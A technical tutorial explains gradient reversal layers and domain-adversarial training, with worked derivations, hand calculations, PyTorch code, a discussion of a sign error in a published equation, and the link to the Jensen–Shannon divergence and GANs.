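# Gradient reversal layers and domain-adversarial training

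## What problem does domain-adversarial training address?

Domain-adversarial training trains a neural network on labelled examples of one kind so that it also works on unlabelled examples of another kind. During training, a second classifier learns to predict which kind an example belongs to from the network's internal features, while the network learns features that make this classifier fail. Ganin and Lempitsky (2015), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, showed how to do this in ordinary deep networks by adding one small component, the gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of a training signal. Researchers have since used the same layer to remove information about personal attributes, such as gender, from a network's features.

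### How a network learns

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of pixel values $x$ and puts out a list of probabilities, one for each possible label. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and it helps to cut the stack in two. The lower part, the feature extractor $G_f$, turns the input into a feature vector $f = G_f(x)$. The upper part, the label predictor $G_y$, turns the feature vector into probabilities. The designer chooses where to cut. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, start from the smallest case, with one layer in each part:

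$$G_f(x) = \mathrm{sigm}(Wx + b), \qquad G_y(f) = \mathrm{softmax}(Vf + c).$$

Training adjusts the parameters, which are the entries of the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$. The function sigm maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and softmax converts the outputs to positive numbers that sum to 1.

A loss measures how wrong the output is. For classification, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step, it computes the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to every parameter $\theta$ and updates the parameter by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\,\partial L/\partial\theta$, where $\mu$ is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, the commonly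 used version, estimates the derivatives from a small random batch of examples at each step.

Backpropagation computes all those derivatives efficiently by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input. For example, a toy network might have a single weight in each part and an input $x = 2$. With $w = 0.5$, the feature is $f = wx = 1$, and with $v = 3$, the output is $o = vf = 3$. If the right answer is 2 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 1 and its derivative with respect to the output is $2(o - 2) = 2$. Multiplying this derivative by $f$ gives 2, the derivative for the upper weight $v$. Multiplying it by $v$ instead gives the derivative for the feature, $\partial L/\partial f = 6$. Backpropagation passes this derivative down to the feature extractor, where multiplying by $x$ gives 12 for the lower weight $w$. One step with a learning rate of 0.01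 moves $v$ to 2.98 and $w$ to 0.38, and the output drops from 3 to about 2.26.

The loss affects the lower weight only through $\partial L/\partial f$, so changing this gradient during backpropagation changes which features the network learns. A gradient reversal layer acts on this gradient.

### Why a trained network fails on new data

Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training examples, but the loss may still be high on inputs that look different, even if a person would have no trouble with the difference.

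For a demonstration, Ganin and colleagues created a dataset called MNIST-M from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits, white on a black background. They blended each digit with a random patch from a colour photograph by taking the absolute difference of the two images at each pixel and colour channel: $I^{out} = |I^1 - I^2|$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the digit's black background (0) leaves the photograph unchanged, while a white stroke (1) turns the photograph into its negative. The stroke is therefore dark where the photograph is bright, bright where the photograph is dark, and almost invisible where the photograph is mid-grey.

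People read these digits with only slightly more effort than the originals, but a convolutional network (the standard type for images) trained on MNIST alone gets little more than half of them right. Ganin and colleagues attribute the failure to backgrounds and strokes that are no longer constant. On MNIST, a feature that responds to any change from dark to bright detects strokes very well, so the network doesn't need to learn anything more complex. On a photograph, the same feature also responds to twigs and window frames, and it responds incorrectly to strokes darker than their surroundings.

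Each such kind of data is called a domain. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, define domains as different probability distributions $p(x, y)$ over the same inputs and labels. The source domain has labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model has to work. In their running example, a classifier learns to predict heart disease from the age and cholesterol level of patients at a hospital in Budapest, and then has to do the same for patients at a hospital in Long Beach, California. The Long Beach patients are older on average, so the boundary that separates sick from healthy patients in the Budapest data is badly placed for them. Medical scanners cause the same problem, since images vary with the scanner's vendor and calibration, and diagnosis systems often fail when they move between hospitals.

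One solution is to label examples from the target domain and train on those. Labelling takes money and expert time, but unlabelled examples are usually easy to collect. Sometimes similar labelled data costs almost nothing to produce. For example, a program can generate half a million labelled pictures of house numbers, but they will not look quite like photographs of real houses.

Unsupervised domain adaptation is the name for learning under these conditions. The algorithm receives a labelled sample from the source domain and an unlabelled sample from the target domain:

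$$S = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad T = \{x_i\}_{i=n+1}^{N}.$$

The goal of unsupervised domain adaptation is a classifier $\eta$ with a low target risk, $\Pr(\eta(x) \neq y)$, where the probability is over examples from the target domain. "Unsupervised" refers only to the target domain, since the source examples all have labels. If a few target labels are also available, the problem is semi-supervised domain adaptation. Researchers still work on the unsupervised version. *PAS* (2026), which tries to estimate the target accuracy before any adaptation, defines the problem in almost the same way.

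The problem cannot be solved without some assumption about how the source and target domains are related. If every picture of a 3 in the target domain were labelled 8, and every 8 labelled 3, the unlabelled pictures would be identical to those of a normal target domain, and no algorithm could tell the two domains apart. Huang, Smola and colleagues therefore assume covariate shift in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*. Under covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Assumptions of this kind cannot be checked directly without target labels.

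### What people tried before

Huang and colleagues, writing in 2006, corrected for the shift by reweighting the source examples. Under covariate shift, the average loss on the target domain equals a weighted average of the loss on the source domain, with weights

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

In the hospital example, older patients from Budapest would count for more and younger ones for less. Estimating the two densities separately is risky, because a small error in the denominator can produce an enormous weight. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem with kernel mean matching, which maps the examples into a very rich feature space and looks directly for weights that make the weighted average of the source examples match the average of the target examples. On 23 benchmark tasks with deliberately biased training samples, it beat unweighted training every time and was the most accurate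 method on 13.

However, reweighting only works if the source data covers the target data, because weights cannot add kinds of examples that the source sample lacks. MNIST contains no digits on coloured backgrounds, so no weighting of it will make it resemble MNIST-M. Even when the domains overlap, a large difference between them concentrates the weight on a few examples, and Kouw and Loog warn that the resulting classifier often generalises poorly.

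Another family of methods transforms the data. In the hospital case, one could add some years to the age of every Hungarian patient and retrain. Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2014), in *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation*, do something similar for image features with hundreds of dimensions. They find the $d$ directions along which the source data vary most and the $d$ directions along which the target data vary most, and write them as the columns of two matrices, $X_S$ and $X_T$. The matrix $M = X_S^{\top} X_T$ brings the source axes closest to the target axes, in that it minimises $\|X_S M - X_T\|_F^2$ (the sum of squared differences between entries). A classifier trained on the realigned source data can then take target data as input.

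The method is fast and needs almost no tuning, but it works on fixed features. When Ganin and colleagues applied it to the last hidden layer of a network trained on MNIST, the improvement on MNIST-M was modest, even though they favored the method by choosing the number of directions that scored best on the target test data. If the network has already discarded the information that separates a 3 from an 8 on a busy background, rotating its features cannot recover it. Kouw and Loog also object on theoretical grounds that making the inputs of two domains match does not make the relation between inputs and labels match. This objection applies to adversarial training too.

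The natural next step was to let the network change its features while it learns the task. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, took a deep image network that already had training on a large photo collection, inserted a narrow layer of 256 units near the top, and trained with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\,\|\bar f_S - \bar f_T\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\bar f_S$ is the feature vector averaged over the source examples, and $\bar f_T$ is the same average over the target examples. The second term is the squared distance between the two averages. If its weight $\lambda$ is too small, the term has no effect, and if $\lambda$ is too large, the term squeezes all the examples together until the features are useless. Tzeng and colleagues chose 0.25.

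Different distributions can have the same average. Suppose one feature takes the values $-1$ and $+1$ equally often in the source domain and is always 0 in the target domain. Both averages are 0, so the penalty is also 0, even though the domains share no values of that feature. Kernel methods can detect such differences by comparing averages in a richer space, but they require choosing the kernel beforehand.

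### A classifier as the measure of difference

Domain-adversarial training compares the domains using a classifier instead of the distance between averages. The domain classifier receives a feature vector and predicts whether it came from the source domain or the target domain. If it predicts well, the feature distributions of the two domains still differ. If even a good classifier does no better than chance, then as far as it can detect, the features have the same distribution in both domains, which makes them domain-invariant. In the example above, any classifier able to check whether a value lies near 0 would separate the domains perfectly.

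Classifiers were already used to estimate how far apart two domains are. Fernando and colleagues describe this as a usual method, in which a classifier is trained to tell the domains apart and a high error indicates a small distance. The new step was to train the features to make the domains harder to tell apart. The domain classifier's parameters are adjusted to lower its own loss, and the label predictor's to lower its loss on the labelled source examples. The feature extractor's parameters are adjusted to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss. The method is closely related to generative adversarial networks, also from 2014, in which a classifier is trained to distinguish synthetic samples from real ones.

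Domain-adversarial training doesn't require target labels. The domain classifier does need a domain label for each training example, but these are readily available because whoever assembled the data knows which dataset each example came from. The label loss is still necessary, because a feature extractor that gave the same output for every input would make the domains indistinguishable but would be useless for reading digits. After training, the domain classifier is no longer needed, and the feature extractor and label predictor run on target examples like any other network.

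Much of the later work follows this plan. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) describes unsupervised methods as typically aligning the feature distributions of the two domains while optimising performance on the source, "with the hope" that the common features carry over to the target. This remains a hope because the assumption about labels cannot be tested.

### Who introduced what

Two groups arrived at the method within three months of each other. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky, at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, released their preprint in September 2014 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2015. They introduced the gradient reversal layer and showed that almost any feed-forward network can use it with standard backpropagation. They tested it on images using deep convolutional networks.

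In December 2014 Hana Ajakan and colleagues, mostly at Université Laval in Québec, released an independent report, *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*. They took the idea from learning theory, which suggested that predictions transfer well when they are based on a representation that does not reveal the domain. Their network had a single hidden layer and no gradient reversal layer. They trained it to tell favourable from unfavourable product reviews in one category, such as books, and tested it on another, such as kitchen appliances. It outperformed a standard neural network and a support vector machine (an older type of classifier), even when all three used the best learned text features of the time.

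The two groups then wrote a joint paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, with Ganin as first author and Lempitsky as last. They posted it on 28 May 2015, and the final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2016. According to the joint paper, the report by Ajakan and colleagues supplied the terminology, the theoretical analysis and the experiments with shallow networks. The name domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, therefore comes from the Québec group, although many people now associate it with the layer from Skolkovo. The joint paper also added an application, recognising the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. The similarly named "DaNN" in the results of Tzeng and colleagues is a different network, which matches feature averages and has no adversary.

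## How does one backward pass train the features and the classifier they must fool?

Ganin and Lempitsky built a network that splits into two branches after the feature extractor $G_f$, which has parameters $\theta_f$. The label predictor $G_y$ (parameters $\theta_y$) and the domain classifier $G_d$ (parameters $\theta_d$) receive the same feature vector $f$. The domain classifier outputs the probability that the example came from the target domain. The gradient reversal layer (GRL) sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier.

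### A batch of source and target examples

Each batch in the image experiments has 128 images, half of them labelled source images and half unlabelled target images. The feature extractor turns each image into a feature vector. The 64 source vectors go to the label predictor, which gives the label loss $L_y$. The 64 target vectors skip this branch because they have no class labels. All 128 vectors go to the domain classifier, each with a domain label $d$ that is 0 for source and 1 for target. The domain loss $L_d$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct domain. Target images therefore affect the features only through the domain loss.

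The even split prevents the domain classifier from reaching high accuracy without using the features. If nine tenths of a batch came from the source, the classifier could be right 90% of the time by labeling every example "source". For their network with a single hidden layer, Ganin and colleagues kept the same balance with the smallest possible batch, using one source example and one randomly drawn target example per update.

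The domain classifier is an ordinary small network. Ganin and Lempitsky gave it two hidden layers of 1024 units for most of the image tasks, and a single hidden layer of 100 units for MNIST to save time. They called this part of the design "somewhat arbitrary" and thought tuning it might improve the results.

The domain classifier has to lower $L_d$ while the feature extractor raises it. Gradient descent on a single loss function cannot do both, since it moves every parameter to reduce that function. But Ganin and Lempitsky wanted to use this kind of gradient descent, which deep-learning libraries already provide, without modifying it.

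### A layer with two incompatible equations

Their solution was a layer $R_\lambda$ that behaves differently in the two directions:

$$R_\lambda(x) = x, \qquad \frac{dR_\lambda}{dx} = -\lambda I .$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input (in this network, the feature vector), $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the reversal strength. In the forward pass, the layer leaves its input unchanged, so the domain classifier receives the same features as the label predictor. In the backward pass, the layer multiplies the gradient from the domain classifier by $-\lambda$ and passes the result to the feature extractor.

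No mathematical function satisfies both equations, because the derivative of $R(x) = x$ is $I$. Ganin and Lempitsky acknowledge this and call the layer a "pseudo-function". It works because a programmer can write a layer's forward and backward procedures separately, and the library doesn't check during training that the second is the derivative of the first. The layer has no parameters to learn. The designer sets $\lambda$, either as a constant or on a schedule.

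### Deriving the three updates

Write $r = R_\lambda(f)$ for the vector that enters the domain classifier.

On the label branch there is no GRL, so $\theta_y$ and $\theta_f$ both receive the ordinary derivatives of $L_y$.

On the domain branch, backpropagation reaches the domain classifier's parameters first. The GRL lies below them, so it cannot affect their gradient, and $\theta_d$ receives the ordinary derivative $\partial L_d/\partial\theta_d$. The gradient then continues down through the layer to the feature extractor, where the chain rule gives

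$$\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial r}\cdot\frac{dR_\lambda}{df}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_f} \;=\; -\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial r}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_f}.$$

Since $r$ and $f$ have the same value, the product on the right, apart from the factor $-\lambda$, is the true derivative of the domain loss with respect to $\theta_f$. At the fork, backpropagation adds the gradients from the two branches, as it does wherever one value feeds two computations. With learning rate $\mu$, the updates are

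$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right),$$

$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_d}.$$

Only the feature extractor's update contains the reversed gradient of the domain loss. Both classifiers descend their own losses as if the rest of the network were fixed. Whether repeated updates reach a stable point depends on the underlying min-max problem.

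### One training step by hand

A network with one weight in each part shows the arithmetic. Take a source example ($d = 0$) with input $x = 1$ and label $y = 1$. The feature weight is $w = 0.5$, the label weight is $v = 1$ and the domain weight is $u = -2$. Both classifiers apply the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to get a probability and use the negative log-probability as their loss. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$.

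The feature is $f = wx = 0.5$. The label predictor computes $\sigma(vf) = \sigma(0.5) = 0.622$, the probability that the label is 1. The domain classifier computes $\sigma(uf) = \sigma(-1) = 0.269$, the probability that the example is from the target domain. Both classifiers assign the right answer a probability above 0.5, with losses of 0.474 and 0.313.

The derivative of a logistic loss with respect to the input of $\sigma$ is the predicted probability minus the correct answer. On the label branch this is $0.622 - 1 = -0.378$. Multiplying this derivative by $f$ gives $-0.189$, the gradient for $v$. Multiplying it instead by $v$ and then by $x$ gives $-0.378$, the label gradient on $w$.

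On the domain branch, the derivative is $0.269 - 0 = 0.269$. Multiplying it by $f$ gives $0.134$, the gradient for $u$. Multiplying the derivative by $u$ instead gives $-0.538$, the gradient that reaches the GRL. Since $x = 1$, this is also the domain gradient on $w$ before reversal.

The GRL changes $-0.538$ to $+0.538$. The total gradient on $w$ is then $-0.378 + 0.538 = 0.160$, and $w$ falls to 0.484. Without the layer the total would be $-0.378 - 0.538 = -0.915$, and $w$ would rise to 0.592. In both cases $v$ moves to 1.019 and $u$ to $-2.013$.

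Suppose a typical target input is $x = -1$, so its feature is $-0.5$. The domain classifier can separate the domains because the source feature is positive and the target feature is negative. Shrinking $w$ brings the two features closer together. The step with reversal reduces the gap between them from 1 to 0.97, while the step without it would increase the gap to 1.18. Including this target example in the batch would also shrink $w$, since it has no label loss and its domain gradient on $w$ is also $-0.538$ before reversal.

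The step raises the domain loss on the source example from 0.313 to 0.320, as intended, but it also raises the label loss from 0.474 to 0.477. For this example, the two gradients cancel at $\lambda \approx 0.70$. With a smaller $\lambda$, $w$ would have grown and the label loss would have fallen.

### The layer in code

In PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, the layer takes a few lines:

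```python
class GradReverse(torch.autograd.Function):
    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, x, lam):
        ctx.lam = lam              # keep for the backward pass
        return x.view_as(x)        # same values

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, grad_output):
        return -ctx.lam * grad_output, None
```

The backward function has to return one gradient for each input of the forward function. The second is `None` because `lam` is a setting and has no gradient. A training step then looks like this, with `n` source examples at the front of the batch:

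```python
f = feature_extractor(torch.cat([x_source, x_target]))
label_loss  = cross_entropy(label_predictor(f[:n]), y_source)
domain_loss = cross_entropy(domain_classifier(GradReverse.apply(f, lam)), d)

optimizer.zero_grad()
(label_loss + domain_loss).backward()
optimizer.step()
```

One call to `backward()` computes the gradients for all three parts, and one optimiser applies them.

Ganin and Lempitsky used Caffe, an older library. In *Gradient Reversal Branch*, ddtm released a Caffe extension that reproduces some of their published results. For PyTorch, much of the practical knowledge comes from a forum thread, *[Solved] Reverse gradients in backward pass*. The user who started it trained a network on MNIST and tested it on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Adding a gradient reversal layer raised accuracy from 72% to 86%, close to the published 85%.

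A contributor to the thread also found that PyTorch skipped the backward function if the forward function returned `x` itself. This failure is easy to miss because the program runs without an error and trains the network without reversing the gradient. To avoid it, the code above returns `x.view_as(x)`, while the domain-adaptation library dalib multiplies the input by 1.0.

Another contributor avoided the custom layer with the expression $y = -x + \mathrm{detach}(2x)$, where "detach" makes the library treat a value as a constant when it computes gradients. The value of $y$ is $-x + 2x = x$, but its derivative is $-1$ because the detached term has zero derivative. For any other reversal strength $\lambda$, the expression $-\lambda x + \mathrm{detach}((1+\lambda)x)$ also equals $x$ and has derivative $-\lambda$.

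PyTorch's gradient checker, a standard test for custom layers, does not work on a GRL. It nudges each input slightly, measures how the output changes, and compares the result with the gradient that the backward function returns. In the thread *Failure to pass gradient check but the operation is reportedly correct*, a user ran this check on a GRL and got an error. The reply was that the check has to fail, because the true derivative is 1 and the layer is designed to return $-1$.

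A better test is to run the domain loss alone on the same batch twice, once with the reversal on and once with it off. The domain classifier's gradients should be identical. With $\lambda = 1$, the feature extractor's gradients should have the same size and opposite signs. A user in another thread, *How to check the gradients?*, had built a switch into the classifier that allows this comparison. PyTorch adds new gradients to the stored ones, so the feature extractor's gradients will cancel to zero unless the programmer clears them between runs.

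### How the sign goes wrong

One user in *[Solved] Reverse gradients in backward pass* asked why anyone needs a custom layer when they could put a minus sign in front of the domain loss. The worked example shows why, and the table gives the values of $w$ and $u$ after one step from $w = 0.5$ and $u = -2$.

| GRL | Sign of the domain loss | New $w$ | New $u$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | plus | 0.484 | −2.013 | the features hide the domain and the classifier gets better at detecting it |
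| no | plus | 0.592 | −2.013 | both changes make the domains easier to tell apart |
| no | minus | 0.484 | −1.987 | both changes make the classifier fail |
| yes | minus | 0.592 | −1.987 | the features reveal the domain and the classifier gets worse at detecting it |

Subtracting the domain loss without using the GRL pushes the features in the right direction, but it also trains the domain classifier to be wrong. The classifier can do that alone, for example by changing the sign of $u$, so the features don't need to lose any information. Placing the GRL after the domain classifier instead of before it causes the same problem, because backpropagation then reaches the GRL before the classifier's parameters and flips their gradients too.

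Using the layer and the minus sign together is worse, because the two cancel for the features. The mistake is an easy one to make, partly because Ganin and colleagues printed it. Their equation (18), which is supposed to be the objective for ordinary gradient descent, has the form

$$L_y \;-\; \lambda\, L_d\big(G_d(R(f))\big),$$

with a layer $R$ that multiplies the gradient by $-1$. Descending this expression gives the feature extractor $\partial L_y/\partial\theta_f + \lambda\,\partial L_d/\partial\theta_f$, which trains it to help the domain classifier. It gives the domain classifier $-\lambda\,\partial L_d/\partial\theta_d$, which trains it to fail. Both contradict the updates that the paper derives a page earlier and says this objective implements. Changing the minus to a plus restores those updates exactly.

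The conference version has the plus. Equation (9) of Ganin and Lempitsky is

$$L_y \;+\; L_d\big(G_d(R_\lambda(f))\big).$$

It contains a smaller error, comparing the domain classifier's output with the task label $y_i$ instead of the domain label $d_i$. This is unlikely to mislead readers, since target examples have no $y_i$.

The minus sign probably came from the min-max objective $L_y - \lambda L_d$, where it is correct because the features and the label predictor minimize the expression while the domain classifier maximizes it. With a GRL in the network, gradient descent updates every parameter, and the layer reverses the sign of the domain gradient that reaches the features, so the loss needs a plus sign instead.

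Recent papers mostly get this sign right, and some warn about it. *Leveraging Gradient Reversal Loss and Multitask Learning for Datasets-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (Liang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector of synthetic speech on twelve datasets, with an adversary that predicts which dataset a recording came from. It adds the adversary's loss to the training loss and states that the adversarial effect comes from the reversal layer, not from subtracting the loss. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) also adds the adversary's loss when training a network that scores job applicants while an adversary predicts their gender.

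Liang and colleagues also deliberately trained a version without the reversal, in which the features learn to identify the dataset. This version lowered the average error rate across the test sets by 13% relative to a baseline with no second classifier, while the version with the GRL lowered the error rate on the pooled test data by 5%. The two versions are not directly comparable, because the second classifier in the version without reversal had to predict whether the recording was fake as well as where it came from. Still, an accidental sign error may not lead to bad accuracy, so it is safer to check the gradients directly.

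A domain loss that keeps climbing far beyond $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ is also a good reason to check for a stray minus sign. A classifier that gives each domain a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2$, but one trained to be wrong can push its loss up indefinitely because the loss has no upper limit.

### Where to put the reversal strength

The two papers by Ganin and his co-authors also differ in where $\lambda$ goes. In the conference version it is inside the layer, which multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. In the journal version the layer multiplies by $-1$, and $\lambda$ multiplies the whole domain loss. The feature extractor receives $-\lambda\,\partial L_d/\partial\theta_f$ in both cases. The domain classifier's update, however, changes to

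$$\theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_d},$$

so a small $\lambda$ now slows the domain classifier down as well. In the worked example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the feature weight moves to 0.532 under either arrangement. The domain weight moves to $-2.013$ with $\lambda$ in the layer, but only to $-2.001$ with $\lambda$ on the loss.

Both arrangements are still in use. Liang and colleagues put $\lambda = 0.1$ on the loss and use stochastic gradient descent in their first training stage, so their dataset classifier learns at a tenth of the speed it otherwise would. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also put $\lambda$ on the loss, in their case for gender, and search for its best value. Varying $\lambda$ this way changes how hard the features are pushed and may also change how fast the classifier learns, depending on the optimiser. Adam divides each parameter's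 step by the recent size of its gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor on the classifier's loss.

The difference matters most if $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows during training, as it did in Ganin and Lempitsky's experiments. With $\lambda$ in the layer, the domain classifier trains at full speed from the first batch, while the domain loss has almost no effect on the features at first. *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* is a recent example.

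In that 2026 paper, the adversary predicts whether a recording came from the largest recruitment site or another, and the growing coefficient is applied inside the gradient reversal layer. The stated reason is that the site classifier should learn its task before the reversal reaches full strength. If the coefficient scaled the classifier's whole loss instead, the classifier would barely train at first, and as the reversal grew, the features would start to respond to a classifier that had learned very little.

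Copying a formula into code can cause two errors of scale. One is putting $\lambda$ in both places, which multiplies the features' domain gradient by $\lambda^2$, so an intended 0.1 becomes 0.01. The other is overlooking a difference in averaging. The journal version adds the average domain loss over source examples to the average over target examples, while a standard loss function in code, like the one above, averages over the whole batch. With an even split, the batch average is half the published sum, so a $\lambda$ of 1 in the code corresponds to 0.5 in the published formula.

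### Alternating updates instead

Domain-adversarial training can also be done without a GRL by alternating between two optimisers, as is usual for generative adversarial networks. The first optimiser updates only $\theta_d$, taking one or more steps to lower $L_d$ while the features stay fixed. The second updates $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$, taking a step to lower $L_y - \lambda L_d$ while the domain classifier stays fixed. Here the minus sign belongs in the loss because the second optimiser does not update $\theta_d$.

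If both optimisers compute their gradients before either takes a step, and each takes one plain gradient step, the result is identical to the GRL's. This requires a second backward pass through the domain classifier. True alternation gives a slightly different result, because the features' gradient is computed using a domain classifier that has already been updated. In the worked example, this puts $w$ at 0.4839 instead of 0.4840. The results differ clearly only when the domain classifier takes many steps for each step of the features, which trains the features against a stronger classifier.

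*Open Set Domain Adaptation by Extreme Value Theory* (2021) prefers the GRL because a joint step needs fewer gradient computations and nobody has to choose how many steps each side takes before the other's turn. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017), which uses an adversary to remove a chosen attribute from a representation, argues that alternation gives more control over the balance between the two sides. This helps to avoid saturation, where one side gets so far ahead that the other receives almost no gradient. The paper still uses the GRL, citing earlier work that found joint training easier to optimise because the two sides stay in step. It reports no comparison of its own, so the case for joint training rests more on convenience than on measured accuracy.

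Simultaneous updates do not require a GRL either. *Adversarial Feature Learning* (2016), which adds an encoder to a generative network, first describes training in alternating steps, then updates all the parts at once for efficiency. It gives the two sides different losses, an option that Ganin and Lempitsky also describe in an appendix. In their version, the domain classifier lowers the usual domain loss, while the features lower the same loss with the domain labels swapped, so source examples count as target and vice versa.

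Swapping the labels addresses saturation. In the worked example, the domain classifier assigns the source example a probability of 0.269 of being from the target. The reversed gradient at the classifier's output is $-0.269$, while the swapped labels give a stronger gradient in the same direction, $0.269 - 1 = -0.731$. If the classifier were nearly certain, with a probability of 0.01, the reversed gradient would shrink to $-0.01$ and the swapped one would grow to $-0.99$. No constant $\lambda$ can reproduce this effect, because the ratio between the two gradients depends on the example. The advantage should be largest early in training, when the domains are still easy to tell apart. Ganin and Lempitsky tried the swapped labels and saw no significant improvement.

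## What min-max problem is being solved, and does training reach its solution?

The updates in a domain-adversarial network do not all descend the same function. The feature extractor and the label predictor lower a quantity $E$, and the domain classifier raises it. Ganin and Lempitsky define $E$ as the label loss minus $\lambda$ times the domain loss:

$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d) = L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda\,L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d).$$

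The label loss does not depend on $\theta_d$, so the domain classifier raises $E$ by lowering its own loss. Training looks for parameters $\theta_f^*$, $\theta_y^*$ and $\theta_d^*$ that satisfy, for every other choice of $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$,

$$E(\theta_f^*,\theta_y^*,\theta_d)\;\le\;E(\theta_f^*,\theta_y^*,\theta_d^*)\;\le\;E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d^*).$$

At such a point, called a saddle point, neither side can improve by changing its own parameters while the other side stays fixed. The name comes from surfaces like $x^2 - y^2$, which curve upwards in one direction and downwards in the other. The average updates are zero at a saddle point, so a network that reaches one stays there. But the updates can also be zero at points that are not saddle points, and training may never settle at any point.

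### What a perfect domain classifier measures

Suppose half the examples come from each domain. Let $p_S(f)$ and $p_T(f)$ be the probability densities of the feature vector in the source and target domains, and let $D(f)$ be the domain classifier's probability for "target". The average domain loss is

$$L_d = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim p_S}\big[\log(1-D(f))\big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim p_T}\big[\log D(f)\big].$$

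If the classifier can compute any function, it can choose the best output for each feature vector separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(f)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(f) = \frac{p_T(f)}{p_S(f)+p_T(f)},$$

which is the true share of target examples among all examples with that feature vector. Now write $m = \tfrac12(p_S+p_T)$ for the even mixture of the two distributions. Then $D^* = \tfrac12\,p_T/m$ and $1-D^* = \tfrac12\,p_S/m$, and each factor of one half contributes $\log 2$ to the loss. The result is

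$$L_d^* = \log 2 - \mathrm{JSD}(p_S,p_T), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(p_S,p_T) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two distributions are. It compares each distribution with their equal mixture using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log(p/q)]$. The JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, when they do not overlap.

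For example, suppose a feature is either on or off, and is on for 80% of source examples and 20% of target examples. The best classifier gives the more likely domain a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is 0.500 and the divergence is 0.193, which add up to 0.693.

With a perfect domain classifier, the feature extractor and label predictor therefore minimise

$$L_y + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_S,p_T) - \lambda\log 2.$$

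The last term is constant, so the features are trained to predict the labels and to shrink the divergence, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second goal relative to the first.

A real classifier's loss is never below $L_d^*$, so $\log 2 - L_d$ can underestimate the divergence but never overestimate it. A domain loss close to $\log 2$ may mean that the features contain little information about the domain, or only that this classifier has failed to detect it.

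Another problem is that the divergence stays constant as distributions move closer, until they overlap. If a feature is always 0 in the source domain and always 1 in the target domain, the divergence is $\log 2$, and it is still $\log 2$ if the target value moves to 0.01. A perfect classifier would provide no gradient here, so training has to rely on the smoother boundary of an imperfect one.

### The same game in generative adversarial networks

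Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had derived the same formula for generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns random noise into artificial samples, such as pictures of digits, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. The discriminator maximises the sum of two average log-probabilities, and the generator minimises it. With a perfect discriminator the sum equals $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}$, which is the domain loss above multiplied by $-2$.

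A GAN's real data are fixed, so the generator can reduce the divergence to zero only by reproducing their distribution. In a domain-adversarial network, one feature extractor produces both distributions, and both change during training. Infinitely many feature extractors make the divergence zero, so training relies on the label loss to select a useful one.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that their procedure converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and training updates the generator's distribution directly, as though each probability were a separate adjustable number. The proof works because the objective is convex in that distribution. Real training adjusts network weights instead, and the objective isn't convex in those weights. Their experiments also used only one discriminator step for each generator step. They acknowledged that multilayer networks had no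 such guarantee, but cited the networks' good performance in practice.

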